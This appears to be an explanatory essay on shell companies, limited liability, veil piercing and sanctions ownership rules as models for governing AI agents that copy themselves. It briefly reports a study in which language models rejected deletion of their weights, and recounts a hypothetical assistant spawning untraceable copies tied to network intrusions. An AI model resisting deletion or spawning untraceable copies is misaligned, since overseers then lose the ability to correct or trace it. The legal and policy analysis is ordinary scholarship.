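# Shell companies and beneficial ownership rules as a model for governing AI agents that can be copied

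## Companies, their owners, and AI agents that can be copied

Beneficial ownership rules require companies to disclose which human beings own or control them. Governments adopted these rules because a company can hold a bank account, buy a building or receive a payment without revealing who is behind it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, issued the first international standard on beneficial ownership in 2003 and tightened it in 2012 and 2022. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) lists bribery, tax fraud, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion among the criminal uses of companies, but notes that most of what companies do is ordinary and useful business.

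Lawyers and AI researchers now ask whether similar rules could govern AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Starting an agent takes seconds and no paperwork, and a running agent can start others. Someone harmed by an agent, much like a creditor of a company with an unfamiliar name and a rented mailbox, cannot easily tell who is behind it or whether that party can pay.

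### One business, two companies and a borrowed name

Suppose Greta Holm runs delivery vans through a company, Harbour Vans Ltd. The company has separate legal personality, so the law treats it as a person distinct from Holm. Harbour Vans leases the vans and signs the contracts, and anyone who sues over a delivery sues Harbour Vans. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), the fullest legal treatment so far of how to tell AI agents apart, cites two US Supreme Court decisions for the American version of this rule, *Burnet v. Clark* (1932) and *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998).

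Suppose one of the vans hits a cyclist, and a court awards him £400,000. Harbour Vans has £15,000 in the bank and owns nothing else, so the cyclist can collect at most £15,000. Holm loses the £10,000 she paid for her stake but keeps her house. This is limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they put into it but do not owe its debts. The rule encourages investment, since few people would put savings into a business if one bad accident could cost them everything they own. It also means that someone else, here the cyclist, bears the rest of the loss.

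Holm does not hold the shares in Harbour Vans directly. A second company, Kestrel Holdings, holds all of them, which makes Kestrel the parent and Harbour Vans its subsidiary. Limited liability protects a parent company just as it protects a human shareholder, so the cyclist has no claim on Kestrel's property either. Not that there is much of it. Kestrel has no employees, vans or customers. It is a shell company: a company with no real business or staff, which people use to hold assets, sign contracts or hide an owner. (FATF's own wording is a little narrower. It covers companies with no significant operations or related assets, and Kestrel, with its shares in a working business, would be a borderline case.)

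Kestrel's only listed shareholder is Paul Reed, who works for a firm that supplies nominees. A nominee is a person or company that appears as owner or director on behalf of someone else. Reed votes as Holm tells him to and passes on the dividends. Holm is the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever names appear on its papers. Under FATF's definition, only a human being can be a beneficial owner, so a search that reaches another company has to continue until it identifies the person behind it. The definition also covers control as well as shareholding, so Holm remains the beneficial owner even if she holds no shares in her own name anywhere in the chain.

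### What an AI agent consists of

Holm also wants an AI agent to find delivery contracts. The agent is built on a model. Long and expensive training produces the model's weights (or parameters), a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model does nothing until somebody runs it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "system" to mean a model together with the software that runs it, such as a chatbot service with a particular model behind it.

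An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and memory. Chan and colleagues tie an instance to the user who started it and the history of the exchange since then, so for most purposes it is a single chat session. Two people who open the same chatbot use the same weights but two instances. What happens in one does not affect the other unless the instances exchange messages or both act on the same thing, such as a bank account. Hardware is a poor guide to where an instance begins and ends, because a single conversation may move between chips in several data centres.

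Most users never handle the weights. A deployer, an organisation that runs AI systems for users, keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents and starts an instance when a user asks for one. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run an instance without a deployer. In both cases, the host is whoever operates the machine that runs the instance.

Holm's agent is an instance with access to an email account and a payment card. To do the work, it starts three more instances, known as sub-agents, to read tenders, calculate prices and write to clients. Arbel and colleagues note that the makers of Kimi K2.5 advertise up to 100 sub-agents working on a complex task. Sub-agents need not run on the same model as the agent that started them, or even come from the same developer. Arbel and colleagues open their article with an invented household in 2030 whose owner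 taps "Yes" to an offer of faster internet. The household's AI assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house about intrusions into a defence contractor's network, and the cheap agents no longer exist.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In the running example the principal is Harbour Vans, because Holm set the agent to work on the company's business and in the company's name. A client who traces a misleading email back to its principal therefore finds Harbour Vans rather than Holm, and still has to trace the chain of companies that own it.

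Arbel and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "copying an agent". Copying only the weights gives a model with the same abilities but no information about Harbour Vans. Copying the instructions as well, including the standing ones known as the system prompt, gives an agent that does the same job from a fresh start. If the whole memory is also copied, the second agent can continue in the middle of a negotiation, with the same half-written emails and possibly the same card number.

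Chan and colleagues call that last kind of copying a branch and would treat each side of the split as a separate instance, since each can behave independently from then on. If the original agent had sent fraudulent invoices before the split, a client dealing with the copy would want to know. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that an instance's record could include information about its ancestors, meaning the instances it came from, although privacy may sometimes be a reason to leave that out. Two instances can also merge into a third that has the memory of both, while the originals go on running.

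The models' own outputs do not settle which of these things is "the" agent. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares models under different self-conceptions, in which the AI is the weights, the running instance, or an agent with tools. Under the agent conception, the rate at which models rejected deletion of the weights ranged from 19 to 70 per cent of responses across models. In four of the five models, the rate was lower than under the weights conception. Because the answer varies with both the self-conception and the model, it is a weak basis for a legal rule.

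### A hidden owner and an empty entity

The cyclist's trouble could come from either of two causes, and it matters a great deal which.

He may be unable to find the responsible person, which is the problem of the hidden owner. The papers lead from Harbour Vans to Kestrel to Reed and stop there. Real chains are often harder to trace. FATF gives the example of a company based in one country, with a formation agent in a second, a nominee director from a third and a corporate owner created in a fourth. It also cites a World Bank and UN Office on Drugs and Crime study of more than 150 cases of large-scale corruption, which found that companies or similar vehicles concealed the beneficial owner in most of them.

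The cyclist may instead face the problem of the empty entity, where he knows exactly who is behind the company but still collects only £15,000. Suppose Reed resigns and Holm puts her own name on every register. Harbour Vans still owes the cyclist £400,000 that it does not have, and limited liability stops his claim from reaching Holm.

Disclosing a company's owners addresses the first problem, hidden ownership, but helps only a little with the second, companies without money. Courts occasionally make owners pay a company's debts despite limited liability (lawyers call this veil piercing), and a claimant who seeks this needs to know who the owners are. An empty company needs a different kind of rule, one that puts money in the company or makes somebody outside it liable. The two problems also affect different parties. A government that has frozen a sanctioned person's assets mostly needs to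 know which companies he owns, while an accident victim mostly needs a defendant with money or insurance.

Both problems, the empty entity and the hidden owner, carry over to agents. Arbel and colleagues note that holding humans liable for what their agents do is difficult partly because principals may be "judgment-proof, or difficult to locate". In their household story, the logs contain an agent with a plausible name and build number, but nobody will claim it. They expect such concealment to be deliberate quite often, since everyone who uses an agent risks some liability and, other things equal, would rather its actions could not be traced back to them. They compare the multiplication of agents to the habit of forming "subsidiaries of subsidiaries".

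Unlike a company, an AI agent cannot own property or be a defendant under current law, so the agent itself never owes the debt, though its principal may. A victim therefore faces an empty entity when the principal has no money, and someone can easily arrange this by making a shell company the principal. If Holm opens the agent's email and payment accounts in Kestrel's name, a wronged client could trace every message correctly and still have a claim only against Kestrel, which owns some shares in a van business.

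A bill that Argentina's government sent to its Congress on 29 May 2026 would create companies run entirely by AI agents and make those companies liable, with their assets, for harm their agents cause. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib approve of the liability rule but note that the bill does not require disclosure of beneficial owners or provide a registry or digital keys to connect an agent's actions with a company. Without these, they write, the provision "cannot find its defendant". One could add that identifying the company will not help much if it has no assets.

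### What corresponds to what

The comparison between companies and agents rests on a handful of pairs.

| Company | AI agent | Common role |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Agent (one instance, or several working together) | Deals with outsiders |
| Formation, by filing papers | Copying, by starting a new instance | Adds another actor |
| Parent and subsidiary | Agent and sub-agent | One actor sets up another |
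| Beneficial owner | Principal | Stands behind the actor |
| Nominee | Account in someone else's name | Puts another name in front |
| Registered address | Host | Gives authorities somewhere to go |
| Registration number | Identifier for an instance | Tells one actor from another |

Most of the entries for companies already exist. FATF requires countries to record each company's name, registered office, directors and, where one exists, a unique number in a public registry. Fewer exist for AI agents. They have hosts and user accounts, but an identifier that follows an instance between services is still largely a proposal.

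Companies and AI agents can also be combined, which makes the connection between them more than an analogy. Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns for financial transparency, described four such arrangements in a 2025 article. A person might use AI to fabricate an identity and register a company under it, in effect using a nominee who does not exist. A person might also automate the formation of companies in bulk, much as dealers today stock "shelf companies" for later sale. The group regards both as familiar abuses carried out with better tools. It worries more about a company that a human registers and then leaves to an AI system, and most about one that an AI system both registers and controls. In those last two cases, there may be no human who exercises control, which is one of the two parts of FATF's definition of a beneficial owner.

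The group suggests fixing this by counting as a beneficial owner any human who benefits from the company, especially financially, because it assumes that people who start such companies will want the profits. Colombia's definition already includes benefits such as the right to dividends. The group also suggests that this definition could help in rethinking limited liability, so that at least one human is liable for the harm. That would be a separate reform, since a country could record every person who profits from a company run by AI and still hold none of them liable for its debts.

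Proposals for governing AI agents fall into three groups. The first would register agents. Chan and colleagues suggest limited trials of identifiers for instances, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would assign every AI identity an accountable human owner. The second would give agents companies. Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which disclosed humans would own and AI agents would run. The law could then find the humans (which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity) and tell the agents apart by their goals (thick identity). The third would refuse agents companies and hold humans liable. Arbel and colleagues attribute this view to two earlier legal scholars: Lynn LoPucki, who argued for banning algorithms from running businesses, and Jack Balkin, who held that the law's only real question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings.

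## How dividing a business into many companies limits what victims can collect

Most businesses made up of several companies are not trying to hide from anyone. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, explain why the law lets owners divide property in this way. Forming a company separates its property from its owners' other property and determines which creditors have first claim on each. They call this asset partitioning. Limited liability protects the owners' homes and savings from the company's creditors. Asset partitioning also prevents the owners' personal creditors from taking the company's property ahead of the company's own creditors, a protection that is less familiar but, in Hansmann and Kraakman's view, more important. If Greta Holm ran up gambling debts, her bookmaker could at most take over her shares, not the company's vans, so a garage that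 repairs the vans on credit would not need to check her personal finances. Ricks (2017), in *Organizational Law as Commitment Device*, argues for a different theory but grants that this one has "unrivaled supremacy" among scholars of business law.

The same reasoning explains ordinary subsidiaries. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a business that owns both hotels and oil fields. A firm that supplies the hotels with linen can judge how the hotels are doing but knows nothing about oil. If a single company runs both, a bad year in oil may leave the linen bill unpaid, so the supplier will charge more to cover a risk it cannot assess. If each business has its own company, the supplier only has to assess the hotels. Division also has drawbacks. Bankruptcies become more likely because each company has fewer assets to absorb losses, and a parent that sees its hotel company failing may take the company's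 assets before creditors can claim them. Hansmann and Kraakman think division is more likely to be worthwhile the more the businesses differ, which does not explain why an owner would use ten companies to run taxis in the same city.

The linen supplier could have asked its customer for a deposit or refused the order, but the cyclist whom Harbour Vans injured never chose to deal with the company. Before 1855, English manufacturing companies did not have limited liability by law, so many wrote it into their contracts, and the courts eventually upheld these clauses. A company cannot agree such a clause in advance with strangers it might injure, so limited liability towards accident victims exists only because the law provides it. Hansmann and Kraakman call it a doctrine "of very dubious efficiency". The doctrine gives owners a reason to choose a structure that leaves the cost of accidents with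 the people they injure.

One proposal would make shareholders pay a company's unpaid accident claims in proportion to their holdings. Someone with 5 per cent of the shares would owe 5 per cent of the shortfall. California applied this rule to all corporate debts from 1849 to 1931. The usual objection to shareholder liability is that nobody could price a share if its risk depended on how rich the other shareholders were. Proportional liability largely meets this objection, since no shareholder has to cover another's part.

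### Ten companies with two taxis each

In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered what it described as a fairly common way to own a taxi fleet. Four years earlier, a taxi owned by Seon Cab Corporation had run down John Walkovszky and severely injured him. Walkovszky alleged that William Carlton held shares in ten companies, including Seon, each with two taxis and only the insurance that state law required, $10,000 per cab. He said the companies shared financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garaging. He sued all ten companies, the driver, the company that owned the garage, and Carlton.

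He could collect $10,000 of insurance from Seon, plus whatever its two used taxis would sell for, less any mortgages on them. The medallions (the city's taxi licences) were worth much more, but creditors apparently could not seize them.

Two separate protections limited what Walkovszky could collect. Splitting the fleet protected the eighteen taxis owned by the other companies, and limited liability protected Carlton's own property. Under a remedy called enterprise liability, a court can treat the companies as one business and let the victim collect from all of them, but the shareholders remain protected. To collect from Carlton personally, Walkovszky had to pierce the veil, which required facts showing that Carlton was running the taxis as his personal business, for instance by moving his own money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him.

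Five of the seven judges held that the complaint contained no such facts, and dismissed the claim against Carlton. Judge Fuld, who wrote for them, pointed out that if one company had owned all twenty taxis, Walkovszky would have had great difficulty reaching its shareholders, and that splitting the fleet did not make this any easier. Fuld also worried about the thousands of drivers who each owned a single taxi through a company and bought the minimum insurance. If a shortage of assets were enough to pierce the veil, they would lose their protection too. If the $10,000 minimum was too low, he wrote, raising it was the legislature's job.

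Fuld's argument is sound but limited, and it left open enterprise liability, which would treat the companies as a single business. In an earlier New York case, *Mangan*, a court had made a company called Terminal pay for an accident involving another company's taxi, because Terminal's name was on all the taxis and Terminal repaired and dispatched them. But enterprise liability would have given Walkovszky a claim on twenty mortgaged taxis instead of two, which would have helped him little if the profits had already gone to the shareholders.

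Judge Keating, who dissented with Judge Bergan, thought the owners had deliberately kept the companies short of capital and continually drained their income. He read the insurance minimum as a safeguard for the public against people who could not afford more insurance, and doubted that the legislature had meant it to protect a profitable fleet. He would have made shareholders liable if they took part in running a company that served the public and had started it with too little capital for liabilities that were certain to arise. He relied partly on *Minton v. Cavaney*, a California case about a child who drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool had never had any substantial assets, and the court held one of its organisers personally liable.

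Keating's rule would have spared a company that could not afford more insurance, so it would have protected many of Fuld's owner-drivers. Its weakness is that a judge would have to decide, after the accident, how much capital a taxi business should have had. A legislature can set the amount in advance. Capital requirements for companies run by AI raise the same choice between setting the amount in advance and leaving it to a judge.

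Walkovszky rewrote his complaint, and in a second *Walkovsky v. Carlton* (1968), the Court of Appeals ruled that it now stated a valid claim against Carlton, though he would still have to prove it at trial. The 1966 decision is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. Other owners had split their taxis among more companies than Carlton did. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), a case in a New York trial court, the owners had formed 150 taxi companies and filed bonds worth $5,000 per injured person instead of buying insurance. The court inferred that they wanted to lose no more than the bond and two taxis in any accident, however much the other 149 companies owned.

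### How often courts pierce the veil

American courts word the test for veil piercing differently from state to state, but most look for two things. The owner must have controlled the company so completely that it had no real separate existence, and respecting the separation must lead to fraud or serious injustice. Judges then check for warning signs, such as too little capital, missing records, mixed bank accounts, or false statements about who would pay. If Holm paid her mortgage from the Harbour Vans account, she would risk personal liability. If she kept careful books and left £15,000 in the company, she would probably be safe, although the cyclist is no better off in one case than in the other.

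*Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson, 1991) was the first large count of these decisions. Thompson searched Westlaw for cases up to 1985, removed those that did not concern corporate law, and was left with 1,583. For each one, he and his research assistants recorded the type of claim, who was suing, who stood behind the company, and which of 85 possible reasons the court gave. Courts pierced the veil in 636 cases, or 40.18 per cent. The rate was about 41 per cent in the 1960s and 1970s and 39 per cent in the 1980s. No court pierced the veil in the nine cases involving publicly traded companies.

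Two of Thompson's findings contradicted what scholars had expected. Courts pierced less often in injury (tort) cases than in contract cases, even though an injured pedestrian, unlike a lender, cannot protect himself. They also pierced less often when the shareholder was another company than when it was an individual, although a parent company has no house or personal savings to lose. The usual grounds for piercing may explain part of the gap between tort and contract. One ground is that the owner misled the creditor about who would pay. A supplier can claim this, but Walkovszky could not, because he had never heard of Seon before its taxi hit him.

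The 40 per cent does not measure a victim's chance of holding the owners liable because, as Thompson warns, most disputes settle, many decisions go unreported, and the cases that reach a judge are not a random sample. Claimants tend not to bring hopeless cases, and owners tend to pay when their defence is hopeless, so the count describes the doubtful cases in between. It also leaves out victims who gave up because the company had no money.

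Later counts broadly agree with Thompson's. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen 2015) combined his data with data from later studies. Veil-piercing rates had fallen since his count, but the paper found no significant downward trend. It is less clear whether courts pierce more often in tort or contract cases, since a recount of decisions from 1986 to 1995 found more piercing in tort.

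Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, examined more than 300 recent decisions that upheld piercing claims. In about three-quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken assets out of the company. This is a fair answer to critics, who often say that piercing is close to random and that courts should give it up, at least for the claims that succeeded. But the cyclist could use neither ground against an owner who never deceived anyone and never put much money into the company.

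### Moving the money and moving the claims

When an owner has emptied a company, its creditors may not need to pierce the veil. Voidable-transfer law, which older cases call the law of fraudulent conveyance, lets creditors undo certain transfers and recover the property from whoever received it. Under the uniform statutes that most American states have adopted, creditors can challenge a transfer that the debtor made to keep property from them. Even without that intent, they can challenge a transfer if the company got much less than fair value in return and was insolvent or was left with too little to run its business.

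Suppose Harbour Vans had £200,000 on the day of the crash and paid it all to Kestrel a week later. Under rules like these, the cyclist could ask a court to make Kestrel return the money. If Harbour Vans had instead paid out its profits every month for years, while it was solvent and nobody had a claim against it, the cyclist probably could not recover those payments. Walkovszky's lawyer alleged that the owners had "milked" the taxi companies. Fuld replied that the charge was vague, and also premature, because Walkovszky had to win against the company before he could sue over any dividends it had wrongly paid. Even a successful suit of this kind returns only money that the company once had.

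Several large American companies have instead tried moving the claims against them into a new company. Texas law allows a company to split into two and choose which new company gets each asset and each debt. The one that gets the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy. Lawyers call this manoeuvre the "Texas two-step". Under the statute, the split involves no "transfer" of property, so the companies can argue that voidable-transfer law does not apply.

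*Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, describes one such division. CertainTeed, a building materials maker, had sold products containing asbestos for decades. Between 2002 and 2019 it spent about $2 billion on more than 300,000 asbestos lawsuits, and some 60,000 were still pending. In 2019 it split into two new companies. One, called DBMP, took all the asbestos liabilities, $25 million in cash and a siding business worth an estimated $150 million. The other, also called CertainTeed, took everything else. At the old CertainTeed's rate of spending, a little over $100 million a year, DBMP's own assets would have covered less than two years of claims.

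However, the new CertainTeed signed a funding agreement promising to pay DBMP's asbestos liabilities, with no upper limit. So on paper DBMP, unlike Harbour Vans, is not an empty company, and victims can still reach the value of the old business. But they can no longer do so in the ordinary way, by putting their case to a jury. DBMP's bankruptcy automatically halted lawsuits against it, and the bankruptcy court also barred asbestos suits against the new CertainTeed, which is not bankrupt. Victims must instead wait for a settlement in the bankruptcy court. Michael Herlihy, who used to sharpen saw blades from a CertainTeed pipe plant, learned in 2023 that he had mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos.

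The companies have a serious argument for doing this. In 1994, after earlier asbestos bankruptcies, Congress created a procedure that puts all present and future claims into one trust. Without it, people who fall ill soon might be paid in full while those who fall ill in twenty years find nothing left. The argument is much weaker when the business can afford to pay everyone, as Herlihy and the other claimants say CertainTeed can.

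In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit ruled against the claimants by two votes to one, finding that the bankruptcy court had acted within its discretion in keeping their lawsuits on hold and that the claimants had shown no evidence of bad faith. The majority expressly left open whether the two-step is legal and whether Congress may offer bankruptcy to solvent companies. Judge King dissented, finding "pervasive, well-documented and systematic bad faith" (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *Bankruptcy*, 2026). The full court declined to rehear the case in April, and in July the claimants asked the US Supreme Court for an extension of time.

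A company's choice of court matters a good deal. *Fourth Circuit* (Lawall and Sabino, 2025) discusses a decision in which the Fourth Circuit held that a bankruptcy court's power to hear a case does not depend on whether the debtor is insolvent. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, was stricter in 2023. It ordered the dismissal of the bankruptcy of LTL Management, the company Johnson & Johnson had created to hold its talcum powder lawsuits, because LTL was not in financial distress. But that ruling did not address whether companies may split themselves under Texas law, as Global Insolvency notes. *The Year in Bankruptcy 2025* (2026), by Jones Day, which represents DBMP, describes the two-step as still controversial. The Fourth Circuit is now considering another challenge, to the bankruptcy of Georgia-Pacific's asbestos company Bestwall. *Executor In Georgia-Pacific Debtor's Case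 Tells 4th Circuit Stay Relief Warranted* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a victim's executor argued in an August brief that Bestwall had filed for bankruptcy in bad faith.

### Whether the shield changes what companies do

Limited liability might affect only who pays after an accident, not how carefully managers run a plant. A Supreme Court decision on pollution made it possible to test this.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government wanted a parent company to help pay for cleaning up a contaminated chemical plant that its subsidiary had run in Michigan. The Supreme Court held that owning a subsidiary and supervising it in the ordinary way does not make a parent liable. The parent has to pay if there are grounds to pierce the veil, or if it ran the plant itself by directing the operations related to pollution. Before the decision, some federal appeals courts had held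 parents liable more readily, based on their control over their subsidiaries, while others had required piercing. The decision therefore gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little in others.

Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) uses that difference to compare subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with subsidiaries whose parents already had it, before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent in the first group relative to the second, apparently because the plants invested less in equipment that reduces pollution, not because they produced more. The increase was modest, and these plants still had to answer to environmental regulators. But it is good evidence that parents take less care when only the subsidiary has to pay for the damage, and it comes from established industrial companies, not from shell companies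 set up to be abandoned.

How far businesses will go to use this protection was the subject of an argument in the *Yale Law Journal* in the 1990s. Lynn LoPucki, in *The Death of Liability* (1996), started from the fact that a court judgment is worth only as much as the property that the loser owns and has not pledged to somebody else. A business can put its valuable property in one company and its risky work in another, or borrow so heavily against its assets that the lender has first claim on everything. LoPucki argued that computers and standard legal forms were making such arrangements cheaper, and that liability would die out as more businesses adopted them. (He later extended the worry to companies run by algorithms.)

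James J. White replied to LoPucki in *Corporate Judgment Proofing* (1998). He examined financial data on public companies and did not find the growth in secured borrowing that LoPucki's theory predicted.

White had the stronger argument about large public companies in the 1990s, which have reputations to protect and many other reasons to keep assets and insurance. His data are much weaker evidence about small private firms. The taxi cases involved such firms, and all the veil piercing in Thompson's sample involved either them or corporate groups. A fall in the cost of forming another company would also matter most for small private firms. LoPucki's prediction depended on that cost, and White's figures could not show what would happen if it fell much further.

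### What an ownership register would have added

In the leading cases, the claimants already knew who they wanted to hold liable. Walkovszky named Carlton in his complaint. The government knew which company had owned the Michigan plant, and everyone suing DBMP knows that CertainTeed made the pipe. They would have learned nothing about those parties from a public register of beneficial owners.

A register might have helped victims establish some of the facts. Someone arguing for enterprise liability has to find the sister companies, and a register searchable by owner could have listed all ten of Carlton's companies in a few minutes. It might also have helped someone trying to recover a voidable transfer, who needs to know who ended up with the money.

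Court cases are poor evidence of how many claims fail because the owner stays hidden. A victim who never finds out who was behind a company cannot sue that person, and so never appears in a count like Thompson's.

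## How nested shell companies defeat sanctions lists

A government that wants to freeze someone's property may have trouble finding it, because companies can hold it for him and hide his ownership. The main American tool for imposing sanctions is a list of names, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps. Once OFAC lists someone, Americans may not deal with that person without permission, and anyone in the United States who holds the person's property must freeze and report it. Sanctions lawyers call such a person "blocked". To comply, a bank compares the names of its customers and payees with those on the list.

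Suppose OFAC lists Greta Holm. Her bank's software stops a payment to her but lets through a payment to her company, Harbour Vans Ltd, because that name isn't on the list. If OFAC added Harbour Vans, Holm could form Heron Freight Ltd and move the vans and contracts into it. The new company would produce no match until somebody linked it to her and OFAC added that name too. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes a real case in which a company under sanctions for drug trafficking reincorporated under a different name, with new nominal owners, and continued the same operations.

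### Half or more

OFAC's 50 Percent Rule is meant to deal with this. If blocked persons together own 50 per cent or more of a company, directly or indirectly, the company is blocked too, even if OFAC has not listed it. Heron Freight would therefore be blocked from the day it was formed.

A stake held "indirectly", through another company, counts only if blocked persons own at least half of that company. In OFAC's example, blocked person X owns 50 per cent of company A, and A owns 50 per cent of company B. A is blocked because X owns half of it, and B is blocked because A, itself blocked, owns half of B. B is blocked even though X is entitled to only a quarter of its profits. If the chain continued through C, D and E, with each company owning half of the next, E would still be blocked, although X's share of its profits would be about 3 per cent.

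Blocked owners' stakes are also added together. Suppose X owns half of A and half of B, and each of these owns 25 per cent of C. A and B are both blocked, and their stakes add up to 50 per cent, so C is blocked too. The blocked owners need not be connected with each other, so C would also be blocked if one owned 30 per cent of it and an unrelated one owned 20 per cent.

With the percentages reversed, X owns 25 per cent of A and 25 per cent of B, and each of these owns half of C. If nobody else in the structure is blocked, C is not blocked either. X's stakes in A and B are too small for either company to be blocked, so their holdings in C don't count.

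| Structure | X's share of the last company's profits | Last company blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 50% of A and 50% of B; each owns 25% of C | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B; each owns 50% of C | 25% | No |

X's economic interest is the same in all three structures, and it could be much larger in the one that escapes blocking. If X held 49 per cent of A and of B, X would be entitled to 49 per cent of C's profits, and C would still not be blocked. The rule is therefore a poor measure of who gets the money, though it is a rough measure of who can give orders, since an owner with half the votes can usually at least prevent anyone else from running the company against his wishes. The rule is convenient because a compliance officer with an accurate list of shareholders can apply it by arithmetic, but X can use the same arithmetic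 to work out exactly how much to sell to avoid it.

### Asking who gives the orders

The European Union and the United Kingdom also use ownership thresholds, but add a separate test of control. In 2024 the EU changed its ownership threshold from "more than 50%" to "50% or more" (DLA Piper, 2024), and its guidance now adds listed owners' stakes together, as OFAC does. A listed person who can in fact exercise a dominant influence over a company meets the control test, even without a formal right to do so, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Aligns With OFAC's 50% Rule, Expands Sanctions Control Test* (2024).

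The EU's threshold can also be contested. In a Lithuanian case about EM System, a company whose funds a bank had frozen, the EU Court of Justice held that a 50 per cent shareholding creates a presumption that the listed shareholder controls the company's funds. Global Sanctions' *EU Court of Justice judgment on ownership and control* (2026) reports that the presumption is rebuttable and that EM System must have a way to challenge the assessment. A company half-owned by a listed person can therefore try to prove that he does not control its funds, though such proof would not help under OFAC's ownership calculation.

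Britain still requires more than 50 per cent, so a joint venture split equally between a listed and an unlisted partner falls outside its ownership test, though it may well fall within the control test. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), a company meets the control test if one could reasonably expect the listed person, if he chose, to direct its affairs according to his wishes, even if he has never done so. If Holm gave all her shares to a nephew who always did as she asked, OFAC would count her stake as zero, but the British test could still cover the company.

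Such a test is harder to evade but much harder to apply. A bank can look up a shareholding, but it has no register of relatives who act on a sanctioned person's instructions. In February 2026 the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) asked businesses for evidence about the control test because they had complained more about control than about ownership. O'Kane (2026), in *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control*, lists the complaints from the 42 responses: assessments based on limited information are expensive, tests of control can be unreliable, and the difficulties arise most often with Russia, state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. The review is continuing, and OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) says the government is considering a move to "50% or more"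 and adding stakes together, which would align the ownership half of its test with the American one.

### The Affiliates Rule

The US Commerce Department relied on a list of names for years before it tried an ownership rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, which names organisations, mostly foreign, that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. Until September 2025, BIS applied the list only to the legal entities named on it. This covered a listed company's branch in the same country, whatever name the branch used, because a branch is legally part of the company, but a subsidiary is a separate legal entity and was covered only if BIS listed it too.

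BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains why the bureau stopped relying on listing affiliates by name. Listed companies could form new foreign companies and use them to deceive exporters. The bureau frequently published rules to add these affiliates to the list, but each addition took more work, and the owners could still form others.

The new rule, the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed entities together own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. BIS used the Treasury's threshold because exporters should already have been checking for it, and asked for comments on whether the figure should be lower. Control without ownership does not automatically bring a company under the rule, but BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake or shared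 board members as a warning sign that calls for further checks.

The Affiliates Rule also moved much of the work from the government to exporters. Instead of officials finding affiliates to add to a list, exporters must find out who owns their customers, and they are liable for mistakes even if they were not careless. An exporter that cannot work out how much of a customer belongs to listed entities must settle the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping. BIS acknowledged that the government's combined screening list would no longer name every foreign company subject to the restrictions. *BIS's 50% Rule* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the rule excludes US companies even when a listed entity owns half or more of them.

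The Affiliates Rule applied for six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 for one year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), Washington had agreed to suspend the rule in return for China suspending its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports. The firm stresses that the rule has not been repealed and that BIS can bring it back without further notice.

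Six weeks is too short to show whether the rule worked, especially as a temporary licence covered some of the affected trade. The only official figure is an estimate in the Federal Register (2025) that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by 245. The estimate does not include the time exporters would spend tracing owners or the sales they would give up rather than apply, so it may understate the burden, which seems light for a rule covering exporters everywhere.

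BIS has applied a related test to the computing power that AI runs on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting the chips through a new subsidiary in Dublin.

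### Staying under half

A listed owner with 60 per cent of a company can sell 11 per cent of it and keep 49. If the sale is real, the 50 Percent Rule has arguably worked, because the owner has lost his majority. However, OFAC does not recognise an unauthorised sale of property that was already blocked and in American possession, so selling after the listing does not free that property.

An owner who wants to keep control can give the shares to his family. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2021), a research group that studies authoritarian interference, imagined a corrupt official splitting a company equally between himself, his wife and their three children, so that each 20 per cent stake fell below the 25 per cent threshold in ownership-reporting rules. Giving shares to his wife alone would be enough to get him under the Treasury's threshold.

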